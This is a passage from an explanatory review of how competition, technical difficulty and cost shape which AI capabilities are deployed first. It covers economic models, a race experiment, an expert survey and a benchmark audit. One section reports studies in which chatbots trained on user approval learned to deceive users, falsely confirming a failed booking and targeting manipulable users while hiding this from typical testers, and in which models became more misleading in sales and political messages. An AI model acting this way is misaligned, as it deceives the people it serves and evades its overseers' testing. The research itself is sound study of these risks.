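Below these shares the market is in the insufficient-entry regime, and once the risk passes about 73% it is in the no-distortion regime. Raising the risk therefore moves a market from a race to insufficient entry and then to no distortion, while a larger first-mover advantage moves it from insufficient entry to a race. A closer link between the products mostly makes the existing problem more likely.

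Better testing has a less regular effect. With poor tests, the two firms may choose to deploy early even if they decide together, and with excellent tests, each may prefer to wait even without an agreement. The gap between what the firms do and what they would agree to do therefore arises mostly when tests are of intermediate quality. The exception is when the first-mover advantage is so strong that better tests only widen the gap.

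Within a regime, the distortion occurs for some combinations of test quality and linked risk, but not necessarily all. Choi and colleagues also assume that firms wait when both waiting and rushing are stable. Including rushes driven by fear of missing out makes the race to the bottom much more common.

### From timing to order

The model has only one kind of product, so it doesn't rank capabilities, but applying it to several products at once gives an order. With these settings, products with less than a 50% risk are released first and products with more than a 73% risk are held back. Competition can change this order only for products with risks between those levels.

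Within that band, competition can reverse the order of deployment. Suppose one product has a 52% chance of being unsafe, and its customers switch suppliers so easily that an early firm keeps only 51% of them. With perfect tests, each firm prefers to wait, because waiting earns more whether the rival deploys ($23.5 million against $22 million) or waits ($24 million against $20.5 million). The product with a 55% risk and an 80% share for the early firm is deployed first, even though it is more likely to be unsafe. This supports the competition explanation for capabilities that are risky but not hopelessly so and whose customers stay with the first supplier.

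Liability moves the band, whose lower edge is at a risk of 1/(1 + *L*), where *L* is the liability as a multiple of one period's profit. Raising liability from one to three times that profit would lower the edge from 50% to 25%. For a single firm, Choi and colleagues find that private and social incentives agree when the liability equals the total harm divided by 1 + *C*, where *C* is the benefit to consumers relative to the firm's profit. If an unsafe product would cause $500 million of harm and a safe one benefits consumers by $150 million for every $100 million of profit, the incentives agree at a liability of $200 million.

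Choi and colleagues think that firms might still race even if the law sets liability correctly, and they suggest reducing first-mover advantages or regulating risky releases directly. In the example of a rush with a 55% risk, a liability above about $131 million would make both firms wait. The heavier liability works here because the tests are perfect, so it never discourages the later release of a safe product, as it would if the tests were imperfect.

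The results depend heavily on the assumption that a firm can stop the harm from an unsafe product by withdrawing it. One proposed remedy, public support for open-weight models, would weaken first-mover advantages but conflicts with this assumption, because a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. The economic model also leaves out spending on safety, so a firm can delay a product but can't make it safer. It assumes that firms split the market without cutting prices, although in an extension where competition slightly lowers profits, the race to the bottom occurs in more cases.

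### The last few points of accuracy

A firm also has to decide how good a product needs to be. Li and colleagues model that choice for image-recognition tasks. A firm picks the accuracy *a* that minimises its total cost,

(1 − δ*r*(*a*))*W* + κ(*a*),

which adds wages to the cost of the system, as in their adoption rule. Both *r*, the fraction of the automatable labour that the system saves, and κ, the system's cost, now rise with accuracy. The firm stops where one more step of accuracy would cost as much as the labour it saves.

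To connect accuracy to labour, Li and colleagues use entropy, a measure of how uncertain a choice is:

*r* = (*H*₀ − *H*₁)/(*H*₀ − *H*₂), up to a maximum of 1.

*H*₀ is the uncertainty before anyone looks at the image, *H*₁ is the uncertainty left after the system answers, and *H*₂ is the uncertainty a competent worker would leave. If a picture could show any of 16 equally likely parts and the system narrows them to four, it has removed half of the uncertainty. If the job requires certainty, *H*₂ is zero and *r* is one half. This is partial automation, because a person still has to choose among the four parts. When the system does as well as a competent worker, *r* reaches 1 and the visual work is fully automated.

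The last points of accuracy cost the most because each input has diminishing returns. Li and colleagues adapted an image model in 80 settings, varying the number of categories, the amount of data, the number of training steps and the size of the model. For tasks with two categories, they estimate that each doubling of the training steps removes only about a quarter of the remaining error that comes from too little training. The two systems below handle a two-category task, such as deciding whether a part is defective. Their costs are calculated from the prices in the paper and exclude running costs, which Li and colleagues treat as relatively small.

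| | Smaller system | Larger system |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 25,000 | 100,000 |
| Training steps | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Model size (adjustable numbers) | 250,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Labour saved on the visual work | 80.4% | 91.1% |
| Cost over five years | about $3.8 million | about $23.3 million |

The larger system needs 100 times the training computation to save another 11 percentage points of labour. Suppose a firm expects to spend $20 million on this visual work over the five years. The smaller system saves about $16.1 million of wages and leaves the firm $12.3 million better off. The larger one saves $18.2 million but leaves the firm about $5 million worse off. The firm therefore buys the smaller system and keeps people for the remaining fifth of the work.

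The smaller system is worth buying once the visual work costs about $4.8 million, but upgrading to the larger one isn't worth it until the work costs about $180 million. Partial automation is the best choice between those figures. An industry that spends $500 million on the same work would gain about $34 million more from the larger system than from the smaller one.

The dollar figures are less reliable than the shape of the curve. The paper's training price is about one-twentieth of what its formula gives with the listed inputs. The paper also lists the chip's speed as four trillion operations per hour, but a chip with the rating it describes does that many per second. If training costs much less than the paper's price, the larger system would be worth buying for far smaller firms.

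### Who shares the system

Sharing a system among many firms makes automation worthwhile for more work and makes full automation more common. Li and colleagues estimate that if every firm had to build its own system, partial automation would account for 8.4% of the wages attached to suitable vision work and full automation for only 2.4%. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, because most firms are small. If one system served a narrow industry, automation would be worthwhile for 96.7% of those wages. If it served the whole economy, full automation alone would account for 95.8%.

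Li and colleagues write that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run. Based on their figures, this appears to be true for firms that build their own systems but mostly untrue when many firms share one.

Task complexity matters as well as scale. In the model, when each narrow industry shares a system, AI automates about 24% of airport security screeners' working time, almost all of it completely. Their visual tasks involve few categories, such as whether someone has tampered with a bag. Zoologists spend about 13% of their time on suitable visual tasks, but those involve more than 250 categories, and AI automates only part of that work, about 6% of their time. A seller choosing between the two would start with the screeners, whose work is easier to automate and covers more hours.

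The link between uncertainty and working time is the weakest part of the model. It comes from experiments on reaction times and reading, which found that people take longer when there is more to decide. A radiologist who receives a shortlist of four possible diagnoses may still have to examine the whole scan, in which case the system saves less than the formula predicts. The model also counts only wages, so it omits faster or better work and products that were impossible before.

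The model has no rival sellers either. If two companies build the same system, each pays the development cost and they split the customers.

### Where research goes

A developer's costs partly reflect earlier decisions about where to do research. The branch of economics that studies those decisions, directed technical change, developed largely from the work of the economist Daron Acemoglu. In *Directed Technical Change* (2002), he asks why inventors sometimes produce tools for skilled workers and sometimes for unskilled ones. Inventors in his model want profit, and an invention is more profitable if more people can use it (the market-size effect) or if it helps produce something scarce and therefore expensive (the price effect). When the goods made by skilled and unskilled workers can easily replace each other, the market-size effect is stronger and inventors favour the larger group.

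The model also allows research to be easier in one field than in another. Let η be the number of inventions that a dollar of research produces in a field and *V* the value of each invention to its owner. Research goes where

η × *V*

is largest, and inventors work in both fields only when the two products are equal.

Technical difficulty and competition correspond to the two factors in this product. Ease of research, η, is the reverse of technical difficulty. The value of an invention, *V*, depends on the size of the market and the value of being first. Suppose that $100 million of research yields either four useful advances in coding worth $50 million each or one advance in medical diagnosis worth $150 million. Coding returns $200 million and diagnosis $150 million, so coding comes first. If the value of a diagnostic advance doubled, diagnosis would come first even though it was no easier.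 It would also come first if research on diagnosis became twice as productive.

A field attracts no research if either its ease or its market size is zero. Otherwise, the order in which tasks are tackled depends mostly on which of the two varies more between them. If some tasks are 1,000 times easier than others but their markets differ only by a factor of ten, ease will explain most of the order. Market size will explain most of it when tasks are about equally easy, as different uses of the same language model may be. Market size could also matter more over time, because a general-purpose model makes many tasks easier at once.

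Acemoglu's theory also covers the case in which earlier research in a field makes later research easier, so that η depends on past values of *V*. Hötte found this pattern in American manufacturing, and it makes η and *V* hard to measure separately.

*Market Size in Innovation* (2004), by Acemoglu and Joshua Linn, comes closer to isolating the effect of market demand. It uses changes in the ages of the American population to predict demand for different kinds of drug, and finds that more new drugs appeared in the categories whose markets were growing. An ageing population increases demand for heart medicines without making them easier to discover, so the result shows that demand can direct research on its own. The study doesn't measure how large this effect would be in AI, where a rival's product is easier to copy than a patented drug.

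### When firms spend too little on safety

The timing model treats the chance of harm as fixed, but firms can reduce it by spending more. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, explain when firms won't do so. Responsible development means more testing and research, and sometimes abandoning a profitable product or limiting its performance, for example by capping a self-driving car's speed. Companies would still do the right amount of it in a well-functioning market with well-informed buyers, because buyers would pay more for safer products.

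AI developers will do too little to make their systems safe if buyers can't judge how safe a system is, or if much of the harm falls on people who aren't buyers. Both conditions can hold without competition. Competition makes the problem worse if responsible development takes longer and being first is valuable.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that being first may not be valuable. A late entrant can benefit from the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait until the rules are clearer, and some researchers argue that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. The argument by Askell and colleagues therefore applies only to markets with at least a moderate first-mover advantage, as does the race to the bottom in the timing model. It is also weak once one company is far ahead, because the leader then has less reason to trade safety for speed.

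They list five things that help companies cooperate: trust, a large shared gain from cooperating, little to lose if a rival doesn't cooperate, little to gain from breaking ranks, and a large shared loss if nobody cooperates. With the payoffs above, trust makes no difference when the chance of an unsafe product is 55%, because each firm would rush even if it were certain that its rival would wait. At 60%, a firm does better by waiting if it believes there is more than a 20% chance that its rival will wait too, so a public promise might be enough to prevent a rush. Experiments, including a laboratory version of the race, can test whether real people would hold back at such odds.

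Timing affects the outcome in another early model, *To Regulate or Not* (2019), in which Han, Pereira and colleagues simulate developers who copy whichever strategy is doing better. If a decisive lead is achievable soon, developers who ignore safety tend to win. If reaching that lead takes a long time, more risk-taking is better for society under some conditions, and rules that force everyone to be careful can do harm. Developers in the model compete for a single prize, so it is better suited to a race with a finish line than to companies that release new versions every few months.

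### Spending more to get there first

These models assume that all firms can build the product, but in practice some can build it sooner. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown describe two effects of cheaper chips and better training methods. The access effect is that any given level of performance costs less to reach, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that each developer can reach a higher level on its existing budget. The largest spenders therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, even while others are catching up.

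If the cost of training a model to a given level of performance halves every year, a company with $1 billion to spend on training can reach a level today that a company with $125 million will reach in three years. By then, the larger company can use the same $1 billion to train a model that would cost $8 billion today. The smaller company eventually reaches any given capability, but it remains behind the larger one.

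The heavy spender gets first choice of what to release and when, and a three-year lead gives it time to win customers or to test. Spending doesn't necessarily let it choose which capability arrives next, because much of the money goes into general training, which improves many skills together, some of them unexpectedly. Competition to spend more may therefore make all capabilities arrive sooner while technical difficulty still determines much of their order. A company has more control when it pays for training on particular tasks, because it decides which tasks to include.

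### The missing choice of objective

Nearly all of these models take the AI system's objective as given. In the timing model, firms already have finished products. In the model of task choice, the system's objective is to name the correct category, and it is judged against the error rate that 3,778 survey respondents considered typical for workers. Nobody can game that measure. In Acemoglu's theory, an invention is worth whatever profit it brings, so a system that maximises clicks and one that informs people are equally valuable if they earn the same profit. The models can therefore explain why a company releases a recommendation system early, but not why it trains the system on clicks.

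A small change to the timing model adds the choice of training objective. Suppose each firm can either immediately release a system trained on a quick proxy or spend the first period retraining it on a better objective. In the earlier example, with a 55% risk, perfect tests and an 80% share for the early firm, both firms rushed. If retraining never makes an unsafe product safe, the payoffs are unchanged and both firms release the proxy version. If it fixes more than about 16% of the products that would have been unsafe, each firm prefers to retrain whatever its rival does, because it then has a chance of taking the whole market when its rival's product fails. In this model, competition leads firms to use the proxy only if retraining achieves little in the time available.

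## Experiments and expert surveys on competitive pressure

In the economic models, firms work out their payoffs and act on them. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption by putting people in a small race and by training language models on market-like rewards. They have also asked experts how much harm they expect competition to cause.

### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired strangers online and asked each to run a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development at the same time. A Safe choice moved a company forward one step, and an Unsafe choice moved it one and a half. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race took nine rounds on average. The company further ahead at the end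 won 100 points, worth £2. If they tied, each got 50.

Players also earned a few points in each round:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Unsafe development was faster and earned more points, whatever the rival did, but the winner risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a 20% risk. Losers faced no risk but kept only their points from the rounds.

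The maximum risk was the only rule that differed between groups. Every player had one rival and the same prize, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without competition.

The payoffs were less frightening than a 90% risk sounds. The table gives a player's average points in a race of exactly nine rounds, calculated from the rules:

| | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
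|---|---|---|---|
| Both players always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both players always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Player chooses Unsafe once, rival never does | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Player always chooses Safe, rival always chooses Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so there is no race to the bottom. At the higher maximums there is a race, because both players would do much better if both were careful. But a single Unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who never makes one. That first choice carries only a ninth of the maximum risk, so raising the maximum from 60% to 90% hardly changes the temptation to make it.

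### How the players chose

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 paid participants through the website Prolific and included 338 in their main analysis. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. From the second round onwards, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%.

Before collecting data, the researchers publicly registered two main predictions. They expected people to be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and they expected a person's attitude to risk, measured beforehand by a choice between gambles, to affect how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither.

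The gap between the 10% group and the other two is uncertain. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the earlier results, and they recruited the three groups on different dates. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. When the analysis adjusts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the groups are no longer statistically significant.

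The strongest pattern was that players' odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if their rival had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 70%. In a second analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe, the effect in the paper's title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player who was one step behind had about 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe than a player who was level. This result is barely significant when the analysis includes players' first-round choices (p = 0.048) and not significant without them (p = 0.113). By contrast, players who had just chosen Unsafe were estimated to be more likely to choose it again if they were ahead.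 These results are hard to interpret partly because choosing Unsafe puts a player ahead, so reckless players tend to be in front. Fernández Domingos and Han note that they didn't plan these analyses in advance and that the results show associations, not causation.

They also simulated a population of players who used one of four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, starting Safe and then copying the rival's last move, or starting Unsafe and then copying. Simulated players tended to switch to strategies that earned more. When this tendency was strong, the most successful strategy was always Unsafe at 10%, starting Unsafe and then copying at 60%, and starting Safe and then copying at 90%. The simulation fit the experiment best when the tendency was weak and players often switched at random. Because the researchers chose the four strategies after seeing how people had played, the fit illustrates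 their explanation but doesn't test it.

### From players to firms

A game like this can show whether an incentive affects people's choices, but it is a poor guide to the size of the effect in a company. The players were competing for £2 over about 20 minutes. An AI developer has billions of dollars at stake, as well as a board, lawyers and employees who may object or leave. Those differences could make a company more or less careful than a player.

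The players also saw after every round whether their rival had chosen Safe or Unsafe, whereas a developer sees its rival's launches but not most of its testing. Real companies may therefore copy each other's caution less than the players did. They may also wrongly assume that a rival that launches quickly has cut corners.

In the game, a setback hurt only the player who took the risk. When a company releases an unsafe product, much of the harm can fall on other people, which gives the company less reason to be careful than the players had. But some people who would gamble with their own £2 might hesitate to gamble with other people's safety.

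The players' response to their rivals is the result most likely to hold for AI developers, because it agrees with the economic models and with other experiments. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier studies of contests in which people took more risks when doing so improved their chances of winning. The timing model by Choi and colleagues has conditions under which a firm waits if it thinks its rival will probably wait too. The players behaved roughly like this, so a developer's caution may depend more on what it believes about its rivals than on the danger itself.

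But the experiment concerns how carefully people develop one technology. The players could not choose what to build, so nothing in the game could change the order in which capabilities arrive.

### Training on approval

Other experiments study an AI system's objective rather than the people who build the system. They train a language model to win an audience's approval and then examine what else it learned.

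In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on approval from simulated users. Some learned to manipulate or deceive, for instance by telling a user that a booking had gone through when it had failed. In one version, only 2% of the simulated users were easy to manipulate. The chatbot learned to recognise them and behaved properly with almost everyone else, so a developer who tested it on typical users could easily have missed the problem. Extra safety training and filtering of the training data helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

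OpenAI had a milder version of the problem in a real product in 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users. Researchers have since moved from studying how users rate a conversation to studying how audiences choose between competing messages, which is closer to a market.

### Winning customers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to be truthful and keep to the source.

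The training had four steps:

1. The model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or article.
2. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played 20 people with different backgrounds, who each gave their thoughts and picked a message.
3. The researchers trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred and discarded the other.
4. In a second version of the training, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's thoughts about both messages.

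El and Zou then had the trained models compete against the original ones on 1,024 new examples per task. They used GPT-4o as a judge to count the messages that misrepresented a product or spread disinformation. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task and model | Contests won against the original | Type of misconduct | Rate before training | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
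| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

A model no better than the original wins 50% of the contests. The misconduct included claims that the source material didn't support. After training with text feedback, a model wrote a sales pitch that described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. One post about a bombing in Pakistan gave the number of dead as 80, when the article had reported at least 78.

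The paper's summary makes the trade-off look neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the experiment. The 6.3% comes from the version without text feedback, in which misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%, and it is a margin in head-to-head contests, not extra sales. The 14% comes from the version with text feedback. The election figures also combine results from different models.

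Large percentage increases can also come from small counts. The biggest increase in misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches was 57%, again in the version without text feedback, but this was a rise from about nine pitches in 1,024 to about 15. The training hardly improved that model's sales, even though its pitches became more deceptive. El and Zou averaged three runs of the judge, which doesn't show how much the results would vary if they trained the models again.

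### Which results hold up

El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, which they described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, instead of by biography. The trained models won at least as convincingly on average, but the rise in misconduct was patchier. These are the average changes across both models and both versions of the training:

| Type of misconduct | Audience with biographies | Audience with demographic profiles |
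|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | +29% | +18% |
| Populist language in elections | +10% | +19% |
| Disinformation in elections | +25% | 0% |
| Disinformation on social media | +71% | +9% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | +22% | −6% |

Exaggerated marketing and populist language increased with both audiences. It is debatable whether populism counts as misconduct, but El and Zou include it partly because it tends to replace complicated issues with scapegoats. The increase in disinformation depended on the audience, so training on approval doesn't automatically cause it.

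El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on real people. In 925 comparisons, participants preferred the trained Llama model's description 56.2% of the time, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This is good evidence that the simulated customers resembled real readers. But the participants didn't buy anything, so they couldn't discover that a case wasn't silicone and return it. El and Zou suggest that training on real people might produce less misconduct, because people can draw on outside knowledge and penalise false claims.

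### Competition or just a reward

El and Zou describe their results as an effect of market competition, but no companies compete in their experiment. The two messages in each contest come from the same model, and training rewards whichever one the audience prefers. A monopolist that wanted more sales could train its model in the same way. The experiment shows what can happen when a developer optimises for a simple measure of success, whatever the developer's reason for choosing it.

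Competition may still matter if it makes developers more likely to choose such a measure. A company that trains its model only on accurate pitches might lose about six more contests in every hundred to a rival that doesn't. El and Zou didn't study whether a company would accept that loss. The decision depends on what each sale is worth and on the chance that a customer or regulator objects to inaccurate pitches.

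The experiment also illustrates why simple objectives are technically attractive. Training each model took only one pass through the examples and a supply of simulated opinions. Checking whether each claim was true would have added a step, though not a difficult one, since El and Zou's own judge did it by comparing the message with its source. They propose using such checks during training but warn that no set of checks will catch every kind of misconduct.

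A company's rules can also matter. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's commercial service, the service rejected their election data because OpenAI doesn't allow customers to train its models on that kind of content. They found no similar barrier to training on sales or social media. A persuasive election system therefore faced an extra obstacle, although it was about as easy to build as a persuasive sales system.

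### The expert panel

Experts can consider all of these pressures at once, though they have to rely on judgement. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer the same questions several times and read each other's anonymous answers between rounds. The survey had three rounds, from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

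The survey covered 24 risks, and each expert rated the severity of only those they said they knew about. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would add no new safeguards, and again assuming that companies and governments would take practical, cost-effective steps.

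One of the risks in the survey was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states race to develop and deploy AI and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. The 68 experts who rated it gave it an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. They put the chance of catastrophic harm at 16.6% on average without new safeguards and at about 7% with practical ones.

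That drop is unusually large:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without new safeguards | With practical safeguards | Reduction as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

Saeri and colleagues caution that bigger risks may show bigger reductions because they start higher. That can't explain this result, since the risk from competitive dynamics started lowest of the four and fell by the largest proportion. The experts seem to have thought that competition was easier to reduce than the other risks, although different people rated each risk and they may have imagined different safeguards.

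One respondent believed that there were "very easy things industry can do" to calm the race. They suggested that developers share safety research, agree on minimum standards and set up a jointly owned insurance company to police each other. Governments could help by making it easier to share reports of accidents. The respondent was less sure that similar measures would work between countries.

Other experts were more pessimistic. One expected companies to release models even when they knew internally that serious harm was likely, and compared these companies to car and chemical manufacturers. Another had raised their estimates after reading the other experts' comments, because they thought bad competition could be behind many of the most severe scenarios. The experts also disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. Saeri and colleagues report that they differed most over how likely the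 catastrophic outcomes were.

The numbers are best treated as a measure of the respondents' concern. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and specialists often give higher probabilities to disasters than forecasters with good track records do. Only nine of the respondents who gave their type of employer worked for a leading AI company, so few are likely to have seen a launch decision from the inside.

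The survey has a more basic limitation as evidence on the order of deployment, because its definition of competitive dynamics already includes the claim that racing makes unsafe releases more likely. The experts therefore rated how much harm this would do, not whether it happens. The survey also didn't ask which products competition would bring forward.

### An experiment that varies difficulty

Fernández Domingos and Han varied how dangerous a race was, and El and Zou changed what a model learned from. Neither experiment varied task difficulty to test whether it mattered more than competition, though a fairly small experiment could.

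Each participant would be a programmer with two products to build, A and B, and could work on only one at a time. For each participant, one coin flip would determine which product came with ready-made automatic tests, making it easier to build and check. A second would determine which product had a rival. For that product, the first of two programmers to finish would receive £200 and the other nothing. For the other product, the programmer would receive £100 for finishing at any time before a deadline. Equally good programmers would earn the same on average from either product, but as long as they met the deadline, delay would reduce their expected earnings only on the product with a rival.

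| | Rival on product A | Rival on product B |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests supplied for A** | Both explanations predict A first | Difficulty predicts A first; competition predicts B |
| **Tests supplied for B** | Difficulty predicts B first; competition predicts A | Both explanations predict B first |

Because coin tosses determine which product is easier, no other difference between the products could explain the result. About 340 programmers, roughly the number of people Fernández Domingos and Han analysed, would be enough to detect a treatment that raised the share starting with a given product from 50% to 65%.

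The result would depend on the size of the two treatments. A £200 prize would outweigh a set of tests that saved ten minutes, but probably not one that saved a week. The researchers should therefore vary both and estimate how many hours of extra work a prize of a given size can offset. They could also run hidden tests on the finished products to see whether programmers with a rival released worse ones.

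A larger version could involve real AI companies. A foundation could list 40 useful tasks that no company yet offers and publish good training environments for 20 of them, chosen at random. For 20 of the 40 tasks, chosen separately, it could promise to buy the first system that met a set standard. For the other 20, it could promise to split the same sum among all companies whose systems met the standard by a fixed date. After two years, it could compare the groups to see which tasks companies had tackled first. The experiment would be slow and expensive, and companies might ignore the tasks if the sums were small compared with their other revenue.

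## Where developers put their training and testing effort

Developers have to spend money on a capability before they can release it, so their spending is evidence of what decides which capabilities are deployed first. Because companies rarely publish their budgets, researchers have studied the public tests that developers use to measure progress and interviewed people who sell training tasks to the large AI companies.

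### An audit of 43 benchmarks

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks, with the work people do in 1,016 American occupations. They chose benchmarks that require the system to act step by step in an interactive environment, such as a web browser, and that include at least some tasks resembling work.

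The comparison had four steps:

1. They took a list of occupations and their tasks from O\*NET, a United States government database that sorts occupations into 23 broad domains. They also used its list of 41 skills, such as getting information.
2. They added official figures for the number of workers and the median pay in each occupation, which gave an approximate wage bill for each domain.
3. A language model labelled each occupation's tasks as digital or physical.
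4. Another model, GPT-5, read the benchmark tasks and picked all the domains and skills that each one involved.

Classifying every task would have been expensive, so for large benchmarks Wang and colleagues stopped sampling once new tasks added few new domains or skills. GPT-5 classified 10,288 tasks, about 14% of the total. The paper reports the domain shares out of 19,179 examples rather than 10,288, probably because one task can count towards several domains.

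They found that the tasks were overwhelmingly in computing and mathematics, which they say employs 7.6% of workers. Three other domains involve mostly digital work but had few examples. The last column of the table comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026).

| Domain | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples | Share of US jobs |
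|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% | 7.2% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

Management has about a fifth as many examples as it would if examples were proportional to jobs, while the other two have about two fifths. The legal figure looks very small partly because few people work in law.

The benchmarks also concentrated on a few skills. Many tasks tested getting information or working with computers. Wang and colleagues estimate that these skills account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment, respectively, after weighting each skill by its importance in each job. Few tasks tested dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

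### How reliable the audit is

The paper gives two accounts of how people checked GPT-5's classifications. In the main text, two annotators reviewed 90 tasks and agreed with the model about 90% of the time. In the appendix, three graduate students reviewed 20 tasks from each benchmark and agreed with it 92% of the time on domains and 93% on skills. Some tasks were ambiguous, such as building a music recommendation system, which could belong to media or computing.

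Errors on that scale couldn't produce the concentration in computing, but they matter more for the smallest domains. Because 0.3% of the examples is only about 58, a few dozen mistakes would change the legal share considerably.

The audit's employment figure for computing and mathematics, 7.6%, is probably too high. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts it at 3.4%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. O\*NET splits some official occupations into several, so the audit may have counted the same workers more than once by giving each part the full official headcount. Using the lower figure makes the mismatch larger, which strengthens the main finding.

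The figures for digital work are more doubtful because the model had to label every task as either digital or physical, with no category for dealing with people. Settling a dispute between two employees isn't physical work, so the model may have labeled it digital. Some of the 88% for management may therefore be conversation, persuasion and the use of authority, which an agent can't do just because it can use a computer.

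### Convenience or value

Wang and colleagues infer that researchers choose benchmarks more for convenience than for their relevance to jobs or economic value. Researchers favour tasks that are easy to describe in words and have results they can check. The team's best evidence is that almost nobody tests agents on management, although it has a large wage bill and much of the work is digital.

If they are right, benchmark choice follows one part of technical difficulty, the ease of checking, as Wei's law would suggest. But they didn't measure convenience. A proper test would have people who hadn't seen the results rate how easy it is to specify and check work in each domain, then check whether those ratings or the wage bills better predicted the number of examples.

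Most of the people who build these benchmarks are computer scientists, who know software well and can get software tasks free from public code repositories. They might therefore choose programming even if contracts were just as easy to check.

A count of tasks is also a poor measure of effort. The sample includes 860 tasks from ColBench, which Wang and colleagues describe as automatically synthesised and fairly simple, and only 220 from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI created GDPval with professionals averaging 14 years' experience. Many of its tasks take a person several hours, and experts grade the answers against a human professional's work. One such task may cost more to produce than hundreds of synthetic ones. GDPval also covers more kinds of work than nearly every other benchmark in the audit, so it doesn't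 fit the pattern of convenience.

Academics don't lose customers when someone else publishes a benchmark first, so their choices can show what is easy to study but not how a company behaves under competitive pressure. Wang and colleagues treat benchmarks as a main driver of agent development. This is reasonable for public research, but laboratories also train on private tasks.

The audit left out benchmarks in which a model answers a single question without taking further steps. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these benchmarks already cover many neglected domains well. The gap is therefore in testing agents, and may be smaller for AI in general.

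Heavy testing doesn't guarantee good performance either, and a field where tests are easy to build can still be hard for agents. In the recorded attempts that Wang and colleagues analysed, agents could handle more complex tasks in design than in most other fields. Their success rates in software engineering fell sharply as tasks grew longer, despite all the effort developers put into that field.

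### What laboratories buy

The market for RL environments is more direct evidence of commercial priorities. In January 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published an article by Barber and Denain based on interviews with 18 people at environment companies, large laboratories and newer AI developers. One employee of an environment company estimated that requests for training environments outnumbered requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. By that estimate, a study of benchmarks alone would miss most of the demand.

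The interviews and earlier reports give these approximate prices:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Replica of a website | about $20,000 |
| Detailed replica of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One training task | $200 to $2,000 |
| Unusually complex programming task | up to $20,000, but rarely |
| Computing used to train on one task | about $2,400 |

The price of a website replica comes from SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published Kourabi and Patel's article. The computing figure is an estimate by Mechanize, which builds environments. Contracts are often worth hundreds of thousands to a few million dollars per quarter.

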